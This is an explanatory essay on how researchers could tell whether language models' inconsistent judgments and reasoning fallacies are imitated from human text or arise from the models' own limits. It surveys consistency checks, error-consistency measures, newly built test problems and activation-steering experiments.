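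The chess program Leela Chess Zero learned by playing against itself and had no human games to copy, so any inconsistency in its evaluations must come from its own limits. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tested it on pairs of positions that are equivalent under the rules of chess. Leela plays better than any human and was consistent most of the time, but it sometimes evaluated the two positions very differently. Letting it search further ahead made it more consistent, but only slowly, which suggests that contradictions may take a long time to disappear even when extra computation helps.

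### Crossing the corpus with model size

A better experiment would train one architecture at several sizes on two versions of the same corpus, one with a planted inconsistency and one without. The documents could show people choosing between a sure amount and a gamble in an invented currency, with outcomes framed sometimes as gains and sometimes as losses. In the inconsistent corpus, 80% of people would take the sure option when outcomes are framed as gains, but only 20% when they are framed as losses. In the consistent corpus, half the people would always take the sure option and half would always gamble. Both corpora would have the same sums of money, number of documents and overall share of sure choices.

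After training, the researchers would ask each model new questions of both kinds and measure the gap between how often it took the sure option. The gap in the text is 60 percentage points in the inconsistent corpus and zero in the coherent one. The following results are invented, but show what each explanation predicts:

| Explanation | Coherent text, small model | Coherent text, large model | Inconsistent text, small model | Inconsistent text, large model |
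|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| The model's own limits | 30 | 5 | 30 | 5 |
| Falling back on the common answer | 0 | 0 | 60 | 10 |

The effect of the text is the gap with inconsistent text minus the gap with coherent text. If the models are imitating the text, this effect grows from 40 to 60 points as they get better at predicting it. If the incoherence comes only from the models' limits, the text has no effect, and the gap shrinks as model size increases with either corpus. The bottom row describes models that use the common answer only when they cannot work out a better one. The text then has a large effect on the small model and little effect on the large one, so both explanations are partly right. An experiment that varied only the text or only the model size would miss this interaction.

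Giving all of these models the same post-training would show whether it removes the planted gap, and testing them with and without reasoning would separate the effect of size from that of inference compute. The experiments would need several seeds, given how much the choice of seed changed the biases of OLMo and T5.

Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one model on different corpora and called it "costly and unrealistic". Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip. Two corpora with three seeds each would take about 120,000 hours for models of that size alone. But Tice and colleagues found that adding documents only in the last tenth of pretraining produced most of the benefit. Researchers could therefore do most of the pretraining once and use the two corpora only at the end, though the model would already have been trained on a lot of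 human text.

Smaller models are much cheaper to train, and some already exist. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models, covering 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. The models are public, so anyone could test them for incoherence and, for example, compare those trained on the same corpus with and without text from Reddit. However, none of the corpora contains a planted inconsistency, and removing Reddit changes the topics and style of the text as well as how consistent its writers are. Models this small may also fail to understand many of the test questions.

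Making the experiment realistic is harder. Tice and colleagues could use a list of words to find text about AI, but no such list identifies incoherent preferences. A document may be coherent on its own and conflict only with something else its author wrote. Researchers could have a language model rewrite the corpus to be more consistent, but it might add its own biases and would probably change the style. A planted inconsistency avoids these problems, but it is much simpler than the ones in human text and may be easier for a model to learn or notice. Models small enough to train many times may also be too small to correct an imitated inconsistency by reasoning, in which case the experiment would make such inconsistencies look more permanent than they are in the largest models.

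## Tests on a finished model

Outsiders can rarely retrain a commercial model, but they can prompt it as often as they like. They can also examine and change its internal calculations if the developer has released its weights.

### Repeating and rewording a question

Potash's test of seven models relies on the law of total probability. If Z is an unknown fact with possible states z, then

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X given z)

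In one item, X is the closure of a textile plant, and Z is whether a newspaper that has denied the closure is careful or careless. Given the records in the prompt, the newspaper is careful with probability 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the probability of closure is

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Suppose a model gave all of these component probabilities correctly, but answered 0.40 when asked directly about the closure. Potash measures the gap in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p):

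r = log(0.40/0.60) − log(0.307/0.693) = 0.41

On this scale, a move from 1% to 2% counts for about as much as a move from 33% to 50%.

The correction for noise can be written as a formula. If σ² is the average variance between the three wordings of a question, and r̄ is the question's average gap over them, then

persistent part = √(average of r̄² − σ²/3)

Suppose the three gaps on a question are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1. Their average is 0.2 and their variance is 0.09. Subtracting 0.03 from the squared average of 0.04 leaves 0.01, so the persistent part is 0.1, half of what the simple average suggests. A single question is far too few for a reliable estimate, and Potash pooled 83 comparisons for each model:

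| Model | Mean gap | Persistent part (95% interval) | Noise | Lean | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 | −0.01 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.34 | +0.01 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 | +0.08 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.51 | +0.05 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 | −0.11 | 4,400 |
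| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.53 | −0.07 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 | +0.14 | 1,100 |

The mean gap ignores direction and includes noise, while the lean is the signed average. The mean gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 6.1 for Claude Haiku 5.5. DeepSeek's answers matched almost exactly on most items and were consistently far apart on a few. Squaring gives those few large gaps more weight, so DeepSeek's persistent part is larger than its mean gap.

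The leans are some evidence against a shared human source. Many of the items concern a claim that is true only if several smaller claims are all true. People tend to overestimate how likely such claims are, and a model that copied them would give direct answers above the implied ones. Haiku and DeepSeek leaned this way, by up to 0.22 and 0.19 on different versions of these items. But Gemini leaned the other way, by 0.32 on the versions that described the evidence in words instead of numbers. The leans also explain little of the persistent incoherence, most of which varied from item to item.

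If a shortage of reasoning caused the gaps, we might expect longer reasoning to shrink them. Potash found no such link. The two most coherent models reasoned least, though they differ from the others in many ways. Potash also compared three wordings of the same question within each model, and the wordings that drew more reasoning did not have reliably larger or smaller gaps (correlations between −0.08 and 0.13, none distinguishable from zero). However, the length of reasoning was not controlled. Wordings that are harder for a model may draw longer reasoning, which could hide a benefit. Setting the amount of reasoning experimentally would be a better test.

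Persistence alone does not show imitation, because a model that skips the same step every time will also contradict itself consistently. The sampling process that Zhu and Griffiths proposed also leaves a gap that averaging cannot remove. DeepSeek's persistent part was 0.36 on items that stated every probability. These items need only calculation, so a failure to calculate seems a more likely cause than a copied intuition. Noise alone does not show that a model's own limits are the cause, because a model that imitates writers who disagree will also give varying answers.

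One of Potash's items shows how hard it can be to find the cause of a single contradiction. The prompt gave results for 300 batteries from two production lines, and technicians had mostly used slow charging on the older line. DeepSeek correctly gave every figure needed to calculate the share of batteries that would keep their capacity if all of them were charged slowly, which is 60.5%. But when asked for that share directly, it answered 67.35%, the share among the batteries that had actually been charged slowly. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging. The models may have learned this mistake from human text, since people often confuse the two quantities, or they may have stopped calculating too soon. Each model answered correctly about the other charging method, so neither was simply unable to do the calculation.

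### Comparing a model's mistakes with people's

Incoherence imitated from human text should have the same direction as human incoherence and about the same size in the same context. The reversed framing effects that Kraishan found fail this test. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a bias often has only two possible directions and a model could match people by chance.

A stricter test is whether a model and a person fail on the same problems. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, developed a measure of this for image recognition. Two test-takers who are usually right will agree on many problems even if their mistakes are unrelated, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance. If their accuracies are p and q, the expected agreement is

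c = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

and error consistency is

κ = (observed agreement − c) / (1 − c)

Suppose a person solves 70 of 100 problems and a model solves 60. The agreement expected by chance is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.54. If both succeed on 55 problems and both fail on 25, they agree on 80, and κ is (0.80 − 0.54)/0.46, or 0.57. Another model could also solve 60 problems but share only 42 successes and 12 failures with the person. Their agreement would be 0.54, the same as chance, so κ would be zero.

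Geirhos and colleagues used the measure on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average κ was 0.33 between two people, but 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the visual system of primates, also scored 0.07 with people but 0.71 with ResNet-50. Its mistakes were therefore much more like ResNet-50's than like people's.

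The measure would need changes before researchers could use it to study incoherence. It records only whether each answer is right, so it counts a model and a person as agreeing even when they give different wrong answers. Researchers could instead record which wrong answer each one gives, or whether each one contradicts itself on a pair of questions. They would also need to allow for difficulty, because people and models may fail a problem with many steps for the same reason. Geirhos and colleagues point out that shared errors are necessary for a shared strategy but do not prove one, just as two sorting programs can produce the same list by different methods.

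Difficulty could explain much of the agreement between people and DeepSeek-R1 in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), which used 160 problems about finding a plausible explanation. People were right 82.5% of the time on the problems R1 solved and 47.8% of the time on those it failed. The paper argues that simple memorisation cannot explain this agreement, since a model that had memorised the problems would have solved nearly all of them. But a model can imitate people without having seen these particular problems. And 47.8% is close to the 50% that guessing would give, so the problems R1 failed may have been hard or ambiguous for everyone. We would have better evidence of imitation if most people chose the same wrong answer as the model, though there could be some problems like that even with an average near 50%.

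In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) found closer matches on everyday problems. They gave 142 people and 46 models short scenarios such as "The coffee is on the table. Ali turns on the stove." When asked whether the coffee would get warmer or colder, 79% of people correctly chose colder. When stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1% did. Perhaps people assumed that Ali was about to heat the stew, which would make their answer more sensible, though it was scored as wrong. Gemma 4 12B, the model that matched people best, was even more sensitive to such substitutions than they were. Its accuracy across versions of the same scenario correlated with theirs at 0.40. In a second group, people often repeated their mistakes when they saw a problem again, so inattention does not explain the errors.

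DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 resembled people less than Gemma did, although they were more accurate. They were right 90% and 87% of the time, compared with 61% for Gemma and 71% for people. This could mean that people and weaker models share a limitation that stronger models overcome. The results are also consistent with models learning to imitate human text and then going through post-training that rewards correct answers.

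Studdiford and Lupyan then examined which of Gemma's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, were behind its match with people. Some heads responded mainly to details that should not matter, such as whether a painting or a mountain was north of Ali. Others responded to the relation itself, such as north or south. Switching off the heads that tracked irrelevant details reduced the match much more than switching off random heads did, while switching off the heads that tracked relations reduced it less than switching off random heads did.

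They conclude that people and models both respond to the whole pattern of a problem rather than its abstract structure. However, the heads that track details tend to be in earlier layers, so switching them off may disrupt more of the later calculation. Comparing them with random heads from the same layers would help rule this out. Even then, the experiment would not show whether Gemma had learned what people say about stew or had developed the same shortcut independently.

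### Building new problems

Famous tests are a poor guide because models may have learned the published answers. *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024) proposed checking for this by changing a name. The researchers showed models a solved version of the Linda problem before a new one, then renamed Linda "Bob" in the solved version. The name doesn't affect the logic, so a model that had learned the rule should do equally well with either name.

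*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports that Jev, a model intended for making decisions, answered one problem correctly in all 500 responses and an edited version incorrectly in all 500. Both versions asked whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. Jev gave the correct answer an average probability of about 90% in the original and less than 3% in the edited version. Most likely, it had learned the answer to one problem without learning to apply the rule. A researcher who used only the original would have concluded that Jev did not make this mistake. But 500 responses to one edited problem provide little information about how Jev would do on others.

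New wording can therefore reveal a hidden contradiction, but it doesn't identify the cause. For that, researchers would need to vary how much a problem resembles those that people get wrong separately from how much work it requires. They could write some conjunction problems about people like Linda and others about an invented mineral with arbitrary properties. In the easy versions, the model could see at a glance that one option includes the other. In the hard versions, it would have to combine several facts to discover this. Here are some invented error rates to show what each explanation predicts:

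| Problem | Imitation | The model's own limits | Falling back on the common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, few steps | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| Person, many steps | 60% | 40% | 70% |
| Mineral, few steps | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mineral, many steps | 5% | 40% | 40% |

A purely imitated error depends on the problem's subject, while an error that comes purely from the model's limits depends on the number of steps. A model that falls back on the common answer makes few mistakes on easy problems, but on hard ones it does worse when a familiar wrong answer is available. People should take the same test, because they might also make the mistake on problems about minerals. If they do, the researchers would have to compare the models with people's actual answers instead of assuming that only the problems about people are misleading.

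Existing sets of new problems include parts of this design. For *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), researchers wrote 24 scenarios about tests that sometimes give wrong results, and used each with two sets of accuracy figures. In one set, the test detects 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 1% of people have the condition, someone who tests positive has it with a probability of only 8.3%, because

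0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.083

Suppose 1% of people have a condition, and a test detects 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of other people. Someone who tests positive then has a 13.9% chance of having the condition. People often ignore how rare the condition is and give the detection rate as the answer. A model that copied this mistake would answer 80% here, and 90% for a test that detects 90% of real cases. A model that used the right method but calculated badly should give answers scattered around the correct ones. The pattern of wrong answers is therefore more useful than their number for distinguishing the two causes.

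Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, applied this idea to logic. They used a formal theory of human reasoning to generate 383 problems that people should get wrong in a predictable way, and set them in unfamiliar worlds. In one, an alchemist knows that at least one of two descriptions is true. In the first, cosmic dust transmutes and vital mercury bends time. In the second, the dust grants immortality and the mercury affects spirits. The alchemist also knows that the dust grants immortality. It does not follow that the mercury affects spirits, though people are expected to conclude that it does. The first description could be the true one, and the dust could still grant immortality.

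Across 38 models, those with higher scores on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences, were no more accurate on these problems, but a larger share of their wrong answers were the predicted human fallacies (rank correlation 0.36). That share also correlated with estimated training compute (0.49) among the 19 models with estimates. Memorising the problems could not produce this pattern, but getting better at imitating human text would.

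The share of errors that are human fallacies may also rise because stronger models make fewer careless or confused mistakes, even if the fallacies themselves do not become more common. Richardson and colleagues found no significant relationship between a model's ranking and how often it committed the fallacies overall. They also used the theory's predictions in place of new human data. According to that theory, people commit the fallacies by discarding possibilities too early, and a model with limited computation might do the same without copying anyone.

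Reversing the order of the premises corrected 20% to 88% of the fallacies, depending on the model, and the effect was statistically significant in most models. People are also sensitive to the order of premises, but a model could be sensitive to it because it processes text from left to right rather than because it imitates human text. Some of the corrections may also be due to chance, since a model that answers inconsistently will get some failed problems right on a second attempt.

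### Looking for unused ability

A chess model most clearly shows the difference between being unable to do better and predicting someone who does badly. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a transformer with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in the text of 16 million human games. The model was not given the players' ratings. Yet a simple classifier distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, using only the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it calculates as it processes a game. The same method was 69.3% accurate on an untrained network. The model had learned to estimate the players' skill, which helps to predict their moves.

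Karvonen then changed this estimate. He averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games between strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak ones. This gave a list of numbers, or vector, that he could add to the model's activations while it played. The model played 5,000 games in each condition against the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish. Some games began from the normal position and others after 20 random moves. These are its win rates, with draws counting as half a win:

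| Start of the game | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The vector was the same in every position, so it contained no information about which move was best. The improvement from 16.7% to 43.2% must therefore have come from ability the model already had. The classifier labelled 99.4% of the games with random openings as low skill. Apparently, the model treated the random moves as evidence of weak players and predicted that those players would continue to play badly.

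In normal games, the vector helped very little. The average player in the training games was stronger than the model, so the model was probably not imitating weak players. Most of its remaining losses seem to come from its own limits. After random moves, the vector restored only about half of the lost performance. The rest could reflect real difficulty with unfamiliar positions or an imperfect vector. Because a vector can be imperfect, its failure to help does not prove that a model lacks the ability.

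Researchers have tried similar interventions, known as steering, on belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's validity by whether its conclusion is believable. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, asked models whether arguments with two premises were valid. Without written reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B recognised 100% of valid arguments with true conclusions, but 60.9% of those with false conclusions. It rejected 98.0% of invalid arguments with false conclusions, but 67.5% of those with true ones. The average of the two differences, 34.8 percentage points, measures the bias.

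In the model's activations, the direction separating "valid" from "invalid" was similar to the one separating "true" from "false". Pushing the activations along the truth direction could change the model's judgment of validity. Bertolazzi and colleagues then took the model's average activations when judging validity, subtracted its average when judging truth, and added the difference to its activations while it judged validity. The bias fell from 0.348 to 0.072.

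Steering barely changed the model's overall accuracy, which went from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model's mistakes depended less on whether the conclusion was believable, but it made nearly as many, so this is weak evidence that it could reason correctly all along. When the model wrote out its reasoning, the bias fell to 0.096 and accuracy rose to 94.6%, which suggests that it needed more computation, not just a push away from believable conclusions. In Qwen3-14B, steering reportedly raised accuracy from 86.5% to 96.7%, which would be much better evidence of unused ability. However, the steered figure matches, to two decimal places, the figure for the same model with written reasoning, so it may be a mistake.

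Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) did improve accuracy in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*. They built their vector from the difference between cases a model answered correctly and cases in which belief bias misled it. Adding the vector raised accuracy from 78.3% to 85.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 58.2% to 73.6% for Llama 3.2 1B. As in chess, they used the same vector on every problem. But the only possible answers here are valid and invalid, and the direction of steering that helps on valid arguments is the opposite of the one that helps on invalid arguments. Some of the improvement may therefore come from correcting a general tendency to give one answer too often, which would be a less impressive hidden ability than playing better chess.

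The fixed vector did not help every model, so Valentino and colleagues also tried a version that chose the direction of the push for each argument. It compared the model's activations with those for arguments already labelled valid or invalid, and accuracy rose by up to 15 percentage points. This shows that the activations contain information about validity that the model does not fully use. But the method relied on labelled examples, so the result doesn't show that the model could use this information by itself.

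The contrast that researchers use to find a vector also affects what the vector represents. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a prompt, one telling the model that similar past cases are often a reliable guide and the other telling it that they are not. Classifiers given the model's activations could distinguish the two versions with 97.8% accuracy, but they may have recognised the instruction rather than the bias, since the instruction was what differed. Steering with these vectors reduced the bias score by 26% to 32%, perhaps by having much the same effect as telling the model to distrust rules of thumb. It also lowered one Qwen model's score on unrelated tests by up to 19 points.

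None of these experiments on reasoning separates careful writers from careless ones the way Karvonen's vector separated strong players from weak ones. To run an equivalent experiment, researchers could average a base model's activations over texts by people who handle probability well, then subtract the average over texts by people who handle it badly. They would add the difference to the model's activations while it answers new conjunction problems without reasoning. The two sets of texts would have to cover the same subjects in a similar style, or the vector might only make the model sound like a textbook. The researchers should measure accuracy as well as coherence.

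### Combining the results

The best evidence for imitation would be a persistent contradiction that appears on easy new problems whenever they resemble ones people get wrong. If imitation is the cause, the model should choose the same wrong answers as people more often than shared difficulty can explain. A fixed vector that makes the model predict more careful writers should also make it more coherent and accurate, without any extra reasoning.

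The model's own limits are a more likely cause if errors increase with the number of steps, whatever the subject, and agreement with people disappears after controlling for difficulty. Steering should then have little effect. More reasoning should improve accuracy, unless the limit is something reasoning cannot fix, such as a fact the model never stored. If the contradiction appears only after post-training, and the base model clearly understands the questions, a reward-induced bias is the better explanation.

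Results can also be mixed. In Qwen2.5-32B, steering removed most of the belief bias but few of the errors, while written reasoning removed most of both. Plausibly, the model made mistakes because it had too little computation to check the arguments and relied on believability instead. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that it learned to do this because most valid arguments in human text also have true premises. If so, the text influenced which mistakes the model made, even though the writers' arguments were sound.
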